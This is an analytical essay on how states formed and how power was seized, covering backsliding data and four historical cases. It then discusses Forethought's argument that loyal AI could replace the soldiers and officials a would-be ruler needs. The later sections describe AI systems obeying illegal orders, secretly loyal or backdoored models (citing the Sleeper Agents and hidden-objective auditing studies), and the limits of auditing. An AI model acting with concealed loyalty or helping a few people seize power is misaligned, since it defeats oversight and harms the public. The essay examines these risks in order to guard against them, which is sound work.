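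Better weapons could predict larger states without causing them, since some unmeasured development could have encouraged both. The researchers say they use "cause" in a special sense, close to prediction over time. They also measure war indirectly, by counting types of weapon, armour and fortification, on the assumption that people buy expensive defences when their neighbours threaten them. They report a correlation above 0.9 between this measure and the intensity of warfare, but a rich state can also afford more kinds of armour than a poor one facing the same threat.

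Iron weapons and cavalry spread mainly in the first millennium BCE, when Mesopotamia had already had states for some two thousand years or more. They may explain why empires became so large, but they cannot explain the first governments. This difference between how states began and how they grew may also be why the study found little effect of grain while Mayshar and colleagues found a strong one. Grain could have made the first tax collectors possible without continuing to make states larger once nearly every state in the sample grew it.

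### When the river moved in southern Iraq

Comparisons between whole societies can mislead because the societies differ in ways nobody measured. Allen and colleagues avoid much of this problem by studying a single plain in southern Iraq, where the main river burst its banks and changed course around 2850 BCE. Heavy rain far upstream, in what are now Turkey and Syria, caused such floods, so the farmers downstream did not choose which of them lost their water.

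Rainfall was too low for crops. Farmers whose stretch of river had moved, typically by 30 to 40 kilometres, could leave, become herders, or work with other communities to dig long canals. The paper argues that the two families of theories make opposite predictions. If elites founded states to extract wealth, states should have formed along the new river, where the land was still productive. If people founded them to solve shared problems, states should have formed along the old course, which had lost its water.

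To find out, the researchers divided the plain into squares of 5 by 5 kilometres. They used archaeological surveys to identify which squares lay near a river, a canal or a settlement in five periods between 3900 and 2700 BCE. They counted a square as part of a state if it was governed by a city with a palace, temple or other administrative building. Then they compared the change in state control in squares that lost the river with the change in squares whose water supply stayed the same. If, hypothetically, state control had risen by 30 percentage points in the first group and by 16 in the second, they would attribute the difference of 14 points to the loss of the river. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed alike, as they had in the earlier periods.

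The actual estimate was also 14 percentage points, compared with an average of 6% of squares under a state across all five periods. New states accounted for nearly all of the 14 points.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of losing the river | Average across the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Square belongs to a state | +14 percentage points | 6% |
| Square has a canal nearby | +12 points | 28% |
| Nearest city has a defensive wall | +11 points | 14% |
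| Nearest city has left clay tablets, mostly records of tribute | +21 points | 19% |
| Administrative buildings in the nearest city | +0.44 | 0.70 |

The early governments seem to have been weak. Extended families, or lineages, had long settled their own disputes and organised their own work. The head of the leading lineage, the *lugal*, had no direct, enforceable authority over individuals. He coordinated the heads of the other lineages, who got their own people to dig the canals and deliver the tribute. These heads were his ruling coalition, and he depended on them completely. The clay tablets fit this account, since lesser lineage heads appear in them more often once states form. Carneiro's definition of a state requires the power to tax, draft and enforce laws. The *lugal* may not have ruled a state by that definition, so the study refutes Carneiro less clearly than it first appears.

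Losing the river was not enough by itself either. The effect was 18 percentage points where settlement had been dense beforehand, against 3 where it had been sparse. It was 22 points where villages lay in a line that one canal could serve, and about zero where they did not. Most people who lost their water probably just moved.

The study has thousands of observations, but its main analysis covers only one flood, and only five new states formed inside the study area. A peculiarity shared by a few cities could therefore affect the result considerably. Some of the evidence also fits more than one theory. The study counts city walls as a public service, which they were, but people build walls when they expect attack, as Carneiro would predict. Scott suspects that early walls served partly to keep taxpayers in. Canals also gave their supervisors a new way to punish disobedience, by cutting off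 the water.

Governments that began through cooperation did not necessarily stay cooperative. Historians find that, from about 2000 BCE, popular assemblies lost their role in Iraqi government and slavery became more important. Yet rulers still provided some services. Across six river shifts between 5000 BCE and 1950 CE, losing the river raised an area's chance of having a canal by 11 percentage points overall and by 10 points under established states.

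### One cause, two causes or different causes

None of the proposed causes was sufficient. War, farming and opportunities for cooperation were all far more common than states. Farming began several thousand years before the first states, and most groups that shared a problem never founded a government to solve it. A single-cause theory therefore needs extra conditions to explain why no state formed in some places where the cause was present. Carneiro added enclosed land, and Allen and colleagues added dense, well-placed villages.

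War and productive farming are the best-supported explanations for how states grew large. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020) adds support from Africa, Europe and Asia, where large societies were more likely in places that had been farmed for longer and were nearer the horsemen of the steppe. Because this study shares authors with the comparison of 17 drivers, it is not fully independent confirmation. The studies also have not established that each cause works only in combination with the other. The regressions in the comparison mostly add up separate contributions, and their results would look much the same if war and farming each helped on its own.

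The evidence suggests that states formed for different reasons in different places. The cause in southern Iraq was a coordination problem, while in coastal Peru, if Carneiro's reconstruction is right, it was conquest. The causes may also have changed over time within one place. Lineages may have agreed to a weak government, which a later ruler with an army and a treasury could run without their agreement. In that case, a cooperative theory would be correct for the first stage and a coercive theory for the second.

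The condition that appears most often in these accounts is whether people could leave. Amazonian villages and the hill peoples Scott describes kept their independence by moving away, which Peruvian villagers could not do. Farmers who grew roots could keep part of their harvest from a collector without moving. But a government could form even where people were able to leave. In southern Iraq, farmers could have followed the river or taken up herding, and some chose to stay and dig canals. The possibility of leaving limited how much a ruler could demand of them afterwards.

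## How power was seized or captured in modern times

By the twentieth century, states covered almost all habitable land, and few people could escape a ruler by moving to the next valley. Ambitious people now competed to take over existing states, and those who succeeded immediately controlled armies, tax offices and courts that earlier rulers had needed generations to build.

### From coups to backsliding

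Nord and colleagues call any substantial move away from democracy "autocratization". They call it "backsliding" if it begins in a democracy and "democratic breakdown" if it ends in autocracy. Many political scientists use "backsliding" more narrowly, to mean that elected leaders gradually dismantle democratic checks. The narrower meaning is more useful here because it distinguishes this slow process from a sudden coup.

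V-Dem identifies these episodes using an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1. It looks for yearly falls of more than 0.01 and counts an episode once they total more than 0.1. At the end of 2025, 44 countries were in such an episode. Of these, 28 had been democracies when it began, and 15 of the 28 (54%) had already broken down. The final share could be higher, since V-Dem identified eight of the 13 survivors only in its last two reports. But the count excludes episodes that have ended, including some that democracy survived, as in Mauritius, where an election in 2024 reversed the decline. The 54% is therefore not the chance that a democracy breaks down once it starts to decline, let alone the chance that any given democracy breaks down.

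Coups still cause the sharpest falls in democracy. V-Dem lists six one-year drops since 2000 that were larger than the American one in 2025. Five were military coups, in Fiji, Burkina Faso, Myanmar and (twice) Thailand. The sixth was a self-coup in Tunisia, where an elected president overrode the constitution. But over the past 25 years, it has typically been an elected leader who weakened the legislature, the courts and the press over about a decade. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo described this shift in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) and argued that open coups had become rarer since the Cold War. Gradual methods are harder to resist because many of the steps are legal and no single step is a clear signal to act.

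V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, considers the present wave of autocratization longer and broader than the one in the 1930s. According to Re: Russia, he also finds it slower than the twentieth-century waves, and usually less violent and less consolidated. Rulers who have consolidated less power may be easier to remove.

### Income and the survival of democracy

Rich countries are much more likely than poor ones to be democracies. This could be because economic development turns dictatorships into democracies, or because democracies, however they arise, last longer in rich countries. In *Modernization*, Przeworski and Limongi (1997) tried to separate the two explanations with data on 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990. They recorded how often each kind of regime changed into the other at different levels of income per head, measured in 1985 dollars and adjusted for local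 prices. The table combines some of their income bands.

| Income per head | Democracies breaking down each year | Dictatorships becoming democracies each year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 12.5% (9 of 72) | 0.7% (6 of 915) |
| $1,001–2,000 | 5.7% (14 of 245) | 2.5% (18 of 727) |
| $2,001–4,000 | 3.6% (12 of 334) | 2.3% (11 of 476) |
| $4,001–7,000 | 1.2% (4 of 341) | 5.6% (13 of 232) |
| Above $7,000 | 0% (0 of 619) | 3.3% (1 of 30) |

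Across all incomes, 2.4% of democracies broke down in an average year. In the poorest group the rate was 12.5%, which would give a democracy only about a 26% chance of lasting ten years. The risk fell steadily as income rose. Dictatorships showed no such pattern. The richest were somewhat more stable than those just below them in income, though 30 years of observation is very little evidence. Przeworski and Limongi conclude that wealth helps democracies survive, and that the evidence for it creating them is weak.

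The zero in the bottom row is weaker evidence than 619 observations would suggest, because the same few rich countries appear in it year after year. If Western Europe and North America had stayed democratic for some reason other than wealth, the table would look the same. *Income and Democracy* (2009) compares each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of any fixed feature of its history. The association between income and democracy then largely disappears, which suggests that older historical differences made some countries both rich and democratic.

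Hungary is the clearest later exception, though whether wealth failed to protect its democracy depends partly on how democracy is defined. Seven thousand dollars in 1985 was worth about $16,000 in 2018, and Hungarian income per head was well above that when V-Dem reclassified the country as an electoral autocracy, a state that holds multiparty elections but not free and fair ones. Przeworski defined democracy as a system in which parties lose elections. Hungary's ruling party lost one in 2026 and left office, so by his definition the country may never have stopped being a democracy.

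### How historians infer combined causes

Statistics on thousands of country-years can show that income matters without showing how a particular government fell. Comparative historians look in a few cases for conditions that were present together. In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), Theda Skocpol compared France in 1789, Russia in 1917 and China between 1911 and 1949. The three countries differed in many ways, but in each, foreign military or economic pressure had broken the old state's ability to govern, and peasants were organised enough locally to revolt against their landlords. Skocpol argued that a social revolution needed both conditions.

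She then looked at cases where one condition was missing. Russian peasants and workers also rebelled in 1905, but the war with Japan was ending, so the tsar could use his returning army against them. In England in the 1640s the monarchy collapsed, but landlords controlled the countryside and no general peasant revolt followed. Neither crisis became a social revolution. These contrasts are more informative than the similarities among the revolutions in France, Russia and China, because those countries also shared many things that had nothing to do with their revolutions.

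The sociologist Charles Ragin turned this reasoning into a formal method, qualitative comparative analysis, in *The Comparative Method* (1987). A researcher records whether each condition was present in each case and groups the cases by their combination of conditions. When two combinations lead to the same outcome and differ in only one condition, the researcher drops that condition. For example, if an economic crisis and a divided opposition led to a takeover both in a country with a loyal army and in one without, the army's loyalty drops out of the explanation for those cases. Repeating this step produces a formula like Mackie's for the house fire.

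The method needs many cases because each added condition doubles the number of possible combinations. Three conditions produce eight combinations and ten produce 1,024, most of which have never occurred. With a dozen cases and ten conditions, a researcher can nearly always find a formula that fits, even if the fit is a coincidence.

Looking only at successful seizures of power can also make a condition seem more decisive than it is. If ten takeovers all followed economic crises, but 90 other crises passed without a takeover, the successes alone would hide the fact that only one crisis in ten led to one. A takeover that succeeds without a condition shows that the condition is not necessary, but successes alone cannot show that a condition is sufficient. The omitted failures include roughly half of all coup attempts since 1950 and the South Korean president's attempt to impose martial law in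 2024.

Barbara Geddes made this criticism of Skocpol in 1990. In Latin America, she found several countries that had lost wars without having a revolution, as well as revolutions in Mexico and Nicaragua that did not follow a lost war. Skocpol limited her theory to old agrarian empires that had never been colonised, so these cases do not refute it, but they do show how little it would explain elsewhere.

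In one of the four cases below, a very powerful company never came to rule. In two of the others, the same actor failed before succeeding, so the two attempts can be compared.

### The East India Company in Bengal, 1757–1773

The East India Company was a London trading company with a royal monopoly on English trade with Asia. In the 1680s it fought the Mughal Empire, which then ruled most of India, and lost so badly that it had to pay a fine and ask the emperor's pardon. By the 1750s the empire had weakened, and its provincial governors, called nawabs in Bengal, no longer took orders from Delhi. During its wars with the French, the Company had also learned to train Indian infantry in European methods.

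In 1756 the nawab of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the East India Company's base at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook it with soldiers from Madras and ships of the Royal Navy, then joined a conspiracy against the nawab. William Dalrymple writes in *The Anarchy* (2019) that the Jagat Seths, the richest bankers in Bengal, played a leading part in the conspiracy. At Plassey in June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000, but the conspirator Mir Jafar kept a large part of the nawab's army out of the battle. The Company made Mir Jafar nawab, and he paid it and its officers enormous sums.

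Without these allies, Clive would probably have lost or not fought at all. The Company needed them less by 1764, when it defeated an alliance of the emperor, the ruler of neighbouring Awadh and another nawab at Buxar. The following year the emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, from perhaps 20 million people. The taxes paid for an army, which in turn protected the Company's hold on the revenue. Trade alone could hardly have paid for a permanent army of that size, so without the grant the Company might have remained an armed merchant that installed and removed nawabs.

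The East India Company was still weak in London. Its military costs rose, and a famine in 1769–70 killed at least a million people in Bengal, or ten million by some estimates. By 1772 it could not pay its debts and asked the British government for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which created a governor-general with a council and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about governing India. A 1784 Act placed a government board above the directors, and the Crown took over completely in 1858.

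Parliament could take control of the East India Company because the Company relied on Parliament for its charter and on London for credit. The Company's army in Bengal was no use against Parliament or lenders in London. The people of Bengal had no such leverage over the Company, and they gained no say in their government when Parliament took control.

### Germany, 1930–1934

Adolf Hitler first tried to seize power in Munich in November 1923, during hyperinflation. The police fired on his followers, the army stayed loyal to the government, and the attempt collapsed within a day. Germany was already in an economic crisis and Hitler already had armed supporters, so something else must explain why he succeeded ten years later.

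Germany's parliamentary government broke down before the Nazis took power. The governing coalition fell apart in March 1930, and chancellors then ruled by emergency decrees that President Paul von Hindenburg signed. As the depression deepened, unemployment reached about six million, and the Nazi share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932. Without the depression, the Nazis would probably have remained a fringe party. But the United States had a comparable slump and continued to hold elections, so mass unemployment was not sufficient to end democracy.

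Hitler was appointed to office rather than voted into it. His party's share of the vote fell to 33.1% in November 1932. Conservative politicians led by Franz von Papen expected to control him, so in January 1933 they persuaded President Hindenburg to make him chancellor in a cabinet with only two other Nazis. If Hindenburg had refused, Hitler would have had no lawful command over the police, and his support might have continued to shrink.

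After an arsonist burned the parliament building in February, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties, and the police arrested thousands of Communists. In March the Enabling Act allowed the cabinet to make laws without parliament. It needed the votes of two-thirds of the members present and passed by 444 to 94. Twenty-six Social Democrats and all 81 Communists were in custody, in hiding or otherwise absent. The Catholic Centre Party, with 73 seats, voted for the bill.

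The Act would have passed even if every member had been present, since its 444 votes were 68.6% of all 647 members. It would also have passed if the Centre had voted against it and the absent members had still stayed away, with about 371 of 538 votes, or 69%. It would have fallen short of two-thirds, at 57%, only if the Centre had voted against it and every member had been present. Asking whether an event would have happened without one particular condition can therefore mislead, because the Act could have passed without the absences or without the Centre's support, but not without both.

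The army could still have removed Hitler in 1934. Its officers distrusted the SA, the Nazi party's own armed force, and the generals might well have acted if Hitler had let the SA try to replace the army. Instead, he had the SA's leaders murdered in June. When President Hindenburg died in August, Hitler took over the presidency and the soldiers swore a personal oath to him. After that, no one inside Germany managed to overthrow him, and his rule ended only when foreign armies defeated Germany in 1945.

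### Hungary, 2010–2026

Viktor Orbán gained power in Hungary without armed force. BTI (2026), a country assessment by Germany's Bertelsmann Foundation, traces his opportunity to the previous government's failures. A scandalous speech by Prime Minister Ferenc Gyurcsány led to widespread street protests in 2006, and the 2008 financial crisis hit when the country had large deficits and heavy foreign-currency debt. In 2010 Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53% of the vote and just over two-thirds of the seats.

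Hungary's parliament has a single chamber, and two-thirds of its members can change the constitution. That currently takes 133 of 199 seats, according to Pieńkowski's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026). The same majority can rewrite around 60 other laws on key state institutions. The Los Angeles Times' *Magyar wants to take over as Hungary’s prime minister* (2026) reports that Orbán used such a majority to pass a new constitution, change the electoral system and reshape the judiciary. His party, Fidesz, held two-thirds of the seats for 14 of its 16 years in government, according to Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026).

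Orbán's supermajority came first and made the other steps possible. Poland's Law and Justice party also tried to capture the courts, prosecutors and public media, but it never had enough seats to change the constitution, and it lost power after eight years. Orbán would probably have faced similar obstacles with an ordinary majority.

*Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026) describes how Fidesz prepared for a possible defeat. It gave loyal officials terms of six, nine or twelve years so that they would outlast a new government. Its supporters took over 80% of media outlets. A council of three appointees could veto the budget, and if parliament had no budget by 31 March, the president, another loyalist, could dissolve it and call an election.

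Fidesz still lost the election of 12 April 2026. Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, won 53.18% of the list vote to Fidesz's 38.61%, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026). Turnout was 79.6%, the highest in any election since 1990. bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026) puts the final seat count at 141 for Tisza and 52 for Fidesz. The electoral system strongly favours the largest party. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, calls the result almost a mirror image of the 2022 election, when Fidesz won 67.8% of the seats with 54% of the vote.

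Scheppele, writing before July, expected the president and the Constitutional Court to obstruct the new government. Tisza got around them by amending the constitution. OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026), a commentary from a Warsaw research centre, reports that the July amendment ended the president's term early, removed four of the court's 15 judges through an age limit, and abolished the budget veto. An earlier amendment limited prime ministers to eight years in office, which bars Orbán from returning to the post. With nine fewer seats, Tisza would have lacked the votes to pass either amendment, and Fidesz's appointees might have kept resisting for years.

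Critics quoted by OSW warn that future majorities could interfere with state institutions in the same way. Supporters reply that Fidesz would otherwise have kept its influence after losing. Tisza says it will make a constitutional majority harder to win, but until it does, Magyar has the same power to change the constitution that Orbán used. Scheppele also cites research finding that 90% of democracies that recovered from such a takeover in the past 30 years had another autocratic episode within five years. Hungarian voters were able to remove Orbán, but it is too early to say that they have restored a stable democracy.

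### Standard Oil, 1870–1911

John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870. Within two years it had bought most of the other refineries in Cleveland, and by around 1880 it refined about 90% of American oil. Secret discounts from the railways gave it an advantage over its rivals, though economists disagree about how it obtained them. Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein argued in 1996 that Standard helped the railways maintain a cartel by dividing the oil traffic among them, and that in return the railways charged its competitors more. If that is right, Standard could not have become so dominant without the railways' cooperation.

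The company also bought political influence. The journalist Henry Demarest Lloyd wrote in 1881 that "the Standard has done everything with the Pennsylvania legislature, except refine it". In 1908 newspapers published letters showing that it had paid a serving United States senator. But in a federal country with regular elections, no single official or assembly could protect it everywhere. After Ohio's supreme court ruled against it in 1892, the company moved its legal base to New Jersey, where the law was more favourable. Ida Tarbell's articles on its methods reached a national readership from 1902. The federal government sued in 1906 under the Sherman Antitrust Act, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order splitting the company into 34 parts.

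New competitors had already weakened Standard Oil by the time the courts broke it up. Oil discoveries in Texas and elsewhere had helped firms such as Gulf and Texaco grow, and Standard's share of refining had fallen to about 65%. To become a political ruler, the company would have needed a way to command judges and officials or the force to resist them, and it had neither. Rockefeller kept his shares in the successor companies and became richer as their price rose.

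### What four cases can support

For each case, the table records four conditions and whether the actor gained political control. Ragin's method makes it easy to see what the cases have in common and how little we can prove from them.

| Case | Divided political opponents | Own armed force | Great wealth | Legal authority over the state | Political control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
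| Nazi Party | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fidesz | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Standard Oil | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The first two rows differ only in wealth, and the second and third only in armed force, so neither explains the outcome. That leaves divided opponents and legal authority. Standard Oil lacked both, so we can't tell from the table whether either alone would have been enough. The result is also partly circular, since a party with lawful authority over the state already has a good deal of political control.

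In Bengal and Germany, the new rulers at first depended on allies who expected to use them. Mir Jafar wanted the East India Company to put him on the throne, and Papen wanted Hitler's voters without Hitler's policies. Both allies supplied something the new rulers could not have obtained alone, but they lost their influence once the Company had its own tax revenue and Hitler had his own police. Orbán needed no such ally because the electoral system gave him full control at once.

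His two-thirds majority came closest to being sufficient on its own, because it gave him lawful means to change almost every institution that could have restrained him. But it depended on a disciplined party and a weak opposition, and it could not keep him in power once voters had turned against him. The Company also remained exposed to Parliament, and the Nazis to foreign armies, neither of which they controlled, so all three were better at acquiring power than at entrenching it.

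The four conditions can combine in 16 ways, and these cases cover only four of them. Choosing different cases, or judging differently whether the SA counted as a decisive armed force, could change the formula. Selecting cases for being famous and well documented also favours dramatic successes. The cases are enough to refute some sweeping claims, such as that a takeover needs violence or that economic dominance always leads to political rule, but they cannot show how often any combination of conditions succeeds, because that would require counting all the times the combination was present and no takeover followed.

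## Replacing the people a ruler depends on

Clive could not have taken Bengal without Mir Jafar, and Hitler would not have become chancellor without the conservatives around President Hindenburg. The most developed argument for a single sufficient mechanism is that AI could free a would-be ruler from this kind of dependence. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make it in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research institute that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI. Their reasoning has five steps:

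1. Taking and keeping power requires the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, officials and workers.
2. These people can refuse, which limits what a leader can attempt.
3. AI systems could become able to do their work, including the physical work of soldiers.
4. Those systems could be loyal to one person or a small group.
5. That person or group could then seize power, even in an established democracy.

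Longview Philanthropy's 2026 *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* calls this process "coalition substitution". The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. In April 2025, Forethought wrote that such abilities were far beyond those of existing systems but might plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

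### Why a ruler needs a coalition

Selectorate theory explains why even dictators have to keep some people happy. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The ruling coalition, which the theory calls the winning coalition, comes from the selectorate. It may be millions of voters in a democracy but only a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship. A leader can simply pay a few dozen officers, but he cannot afford to bribe millions of people, so he has to offer them things that benefit them all, such as roads and honest courts.

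The theory also explains why a small coalition tends to be loyal. Suppose a ruler needs 1,000 supporters out of 10,000 possible ones and pays each $1 million a year. A challenger who promises the same pay will also need only 1,000 of the 10,000, so a supporter who defects has about a one in ten chance of a place in the new coalition. Defecting is worth roughly $100,000 a year to him, and the ruler could cut his pay almost to that level without losing him. If rulers needed 5,000 supporters, defecting would be worth $500,000 a year, and the ruler would have to pay each supporter about five times as much to keep him loyal.

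AI could shrink the coalition much further. A ruler whose police and tax offices ran on obedient AI might need only 100 supporters, and Forethought expects that he could eventually replace even his closest allies. But he would then depend on the engineers who run the power stations and repair the data centres, unless AI did that work too.

The theory's logic is stronger than the statistical evidence for it. In 2008 Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued that the book's tests had not properly separated coalition size from democracy in general, and that most of the results disappeared when they corrected this.

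### Why some coups succeed

About half of all coup attempts succeed. The most widely used list, compiled by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, contains 475 attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 235 succeeded. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) checked these cases against other sources, dropped 34, added 37 and recorded who had led each attempt. Officers who already belonged to the political elite, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of a ruling junta, succeeded 76.4% of the time, compared with 29% for officers outside it.

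In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh found a similar pattern by military rank, with coups led by generals succeeding more often than those led by majors or sergeants. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, rather than a battle that the stronger side wins or a kind of election that the more popular side wins. In such a game, "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes him. Officers want to avoid both a civil war and the losing side, so each joins whichever side he expects the others to join. They are more likely to believe a claim to have the army's support when it comes from a senior general.

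The Soviet coup of August 1991 fits this account. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but they called off their attack on the parliament because they doubted their troops would obey.

Other cases fit less well. Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and that beliefs mattered more elsewhere. In July 1944 both sides in Germany thought soldiers would not follow a coup while Hitler was alive, so the plot collapsed once officers learned he had survived. In Turkey in 2016 the plotters seized a major television station and announced their victory, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Sutton (2016) adds, in a review of the book titled *Seizing Power*, that generals may succeed more often simply because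 they command more troops.

Coup statistics also have a selection problem, because plotters strike when they think the odds justify the risk of execution. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) argues that a success rate near one-half therefore measures how much risk plotters accept and reveals little about the governments they attack. If AI made coups easier, the number of attempts might rise while the share that succeeded stayed about the same.

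Singh's research partly supports and partly weakens the argument about AI. Forethought calls people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power, but most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. Some of what looks like conscience may have been a guess about who would win. If so, replacing soldiers would remove a weaker safeguard than Forethought supposes.

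A small automated force could be enough for a coup if the rest of the military failed to coordinate against it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that a plotter might need only 10% of military AI systems to be loyal to him if the other 90% did nothing in a confusing crisis.

### Refusal in Seoul, December 2024

A crisis in South Korea tested whether soldiers would refuse a president's orders. At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it, so to keep it in force he had to stop the Assembly's 300 members from voting. Police blocked the gates, and special forces flew in by helicopter and broke windows to get inside. Staff piled furniture against the doors while members climbed over the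 fence. At about 1 a.m. the 190 members who had got in voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon gave way a few hours later. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

Several officers had held back. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon phoned and ordered him to break down the doors and drag the members out, and that he did not comply. Yoon denied giving the order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he received a similar order and told reinforcements to stop before a bridge leading to the Assembly. The Constitutional Court concluded that the Assembly was able to vote because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively.

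This supports the claim that people can refuse, although their refusal was partial. The soldiers deployed and entered the building, and refused only to use force against the members. Some may have expected Yoon to lose, as Singh would predict. But Cho stopped the reinforcements before the vote, when the outcome was still uncertain. Robots that obeyed the president would probably have reached the chamber in time, since little more than furniture and unarmed staff blocked the way.

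Refusing an order can also check a ruler even when someone else carries it out. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned, his deputy also refused, and the third official in line carried out the dismissal. The resignations provoked such an outcry that Congress began moving towards impeachment. If an AI system had replaced all three officials, there would have been no resignations to alert the public.

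Refusal does not always protect democracy, because soldiers can disobey lawful orders as well as unlawful ones. President Joseph Estrada of the Philippines was popular with ordinary voters but fell in 2001 after army commanders said they would no longer follow his orders, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*. AI systems that reliably followed the law would take away generals' power to disobey lawful orders, and could make ordinary military coups rarer.

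### How many people can keep a secret

A plot that needs many people is also hard to hide. Suppose that each participant independently exposes it with probability 2%. The chance that nobody does is 0.98 multiplied by itself once for each participant:

100 people: 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.13, or 13%

10 people: 0.98¹⁰ = 0.82, or 82%

With 1,000 people, the chance of keeping the secret falls to about two in a billion. The 2% is invented, and the results depend heavily on it. If each participant had only a 0.2% chance of exposing the plot, 100 people would keep the secret 82% of the time. Replacing nine-tenths of the participants with machines that would not expose it therefore helps a plotter about as much as finding people who are a tenth as likely to do so.

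Secrecy also makes it harder to prepare when people have to do the work. Yoon confided in very few people, and most of the soldiers learned their task only that night. Telling more people earlier would have left them better prepared but made a leak more likely. AI systems could prepare in detail without anyone else knowing, unless their developers had trained them to report such requests, as Forethought recommends.

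The assumption of independence fails for AI systems. Copies of one model have much the same dispositions, so nearly all of them would make the same choice about whether to report a coup. Someone who used 10,000 copies in a coup would face one large risk of exposure instead of 10,000 small ones. For defenders, the danger is that an error in training one model could remove thousands of potential whistleblowers at once.

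### Three ways AI could end up serving a few people

Forethought's fourth step, that AI systems could be loyal to a small group, can happen without anyone planning a coup from the start. In one of its scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The robots might then carry out an illegal order because their instructions were ambiguous. Davidson thinks existing American law might allow the military to program robots to follow the president's instructions.

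Legislators and journalists can at least see open loyalty of this kind. Forethought's next risk factor is secret loyalty, in which a system appears to serve an institution while working for someone else, as a spy does. Forethought considers senior executives at AI companies the most likely source, especially if AI has replaced the employees who would otherwise notice. Systems already loyal to an executive could build the same loyalty into the systems they help develop, and an army might later buy some of those.

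Experiments have demonstrated parts of this on a small scale. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well until a cue appeared and then to write insecure code. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

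The researchers in both studies built the hidden behaviour themselves, and neither behaviour came close to a lasting political loyalty. In 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to build such a loyalty into a prominent AI system unnoticed, because many people would have to do the technical work. It expects this to become easier as AI takes over AI research. Detection methods should improve too, but the four-team test suggests they will not help outside auditors much if companies restrict what the auditors can see.

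The third risk factor is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might keep the most capable systems to themselves, perhaps because one developer had moved far ahead of the rest, and use them for political strategy, persuasion or hacking. With a large enough advantage, they might build their own military force. They could do this even if the armed forces had bought no AI, so limiting military automation would not prevent it. They would need factories, materials and a long time without effective inspection. Forethought's claim that AI could make such a build-up both fast and secret is among the most speculative in its report.

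The risk factors also reinforce each other. An executive with openly loyal AI researchers could have them create secretly loyal systems, which could give him exclusive access by doing their best work only for him.

### How far armies and governments have automated

No army appears to have replaced a large share of its soldiers with autonomous machines. Longview Philanthropy reports that remotely operated drones have become essential to modern warfare, and that armed forces already use autonomous targeting in loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. Militaries also want AI to plan missions and coordinate whole forces. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only drones and ground robots, but people operated them remotely. A drone pilot can refuse an order as a rifleman can, although one pilot may control more force.

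American policy requires that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve every strike. Cost may not hold robots back for long. Forethought cites an estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour and could cost less than $1 with mass production. Reliability is the larger obstacle, because such robots still can't do everything a soldier does.

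Office work is easier to automate. In December 2025 the US defence department launched GenAI.mil, a service that offers commercial AI models to about three million military and civilian staff. Such figures overstate how far a government has replaced its people, because an official who asks a chatbot to draft an order can still refuse to send it. A better measure is the number of decisions that take effect without anyone able to stop them.

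Such decisions caused harm in Australia with technology much simpler than modern AI. Between 2016 and 2019, a government scheme known as Robodebt sent automated demands for repayment to hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, using a calculation that had no basis in law. Officials reviewing each case by hand might have noticed the mistakes. Automation removed that check, but the courts remained, and a legal challenge eventually forced the government to abandon the scheme and refund the money.

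### Whether AI would refuse an unlawful order

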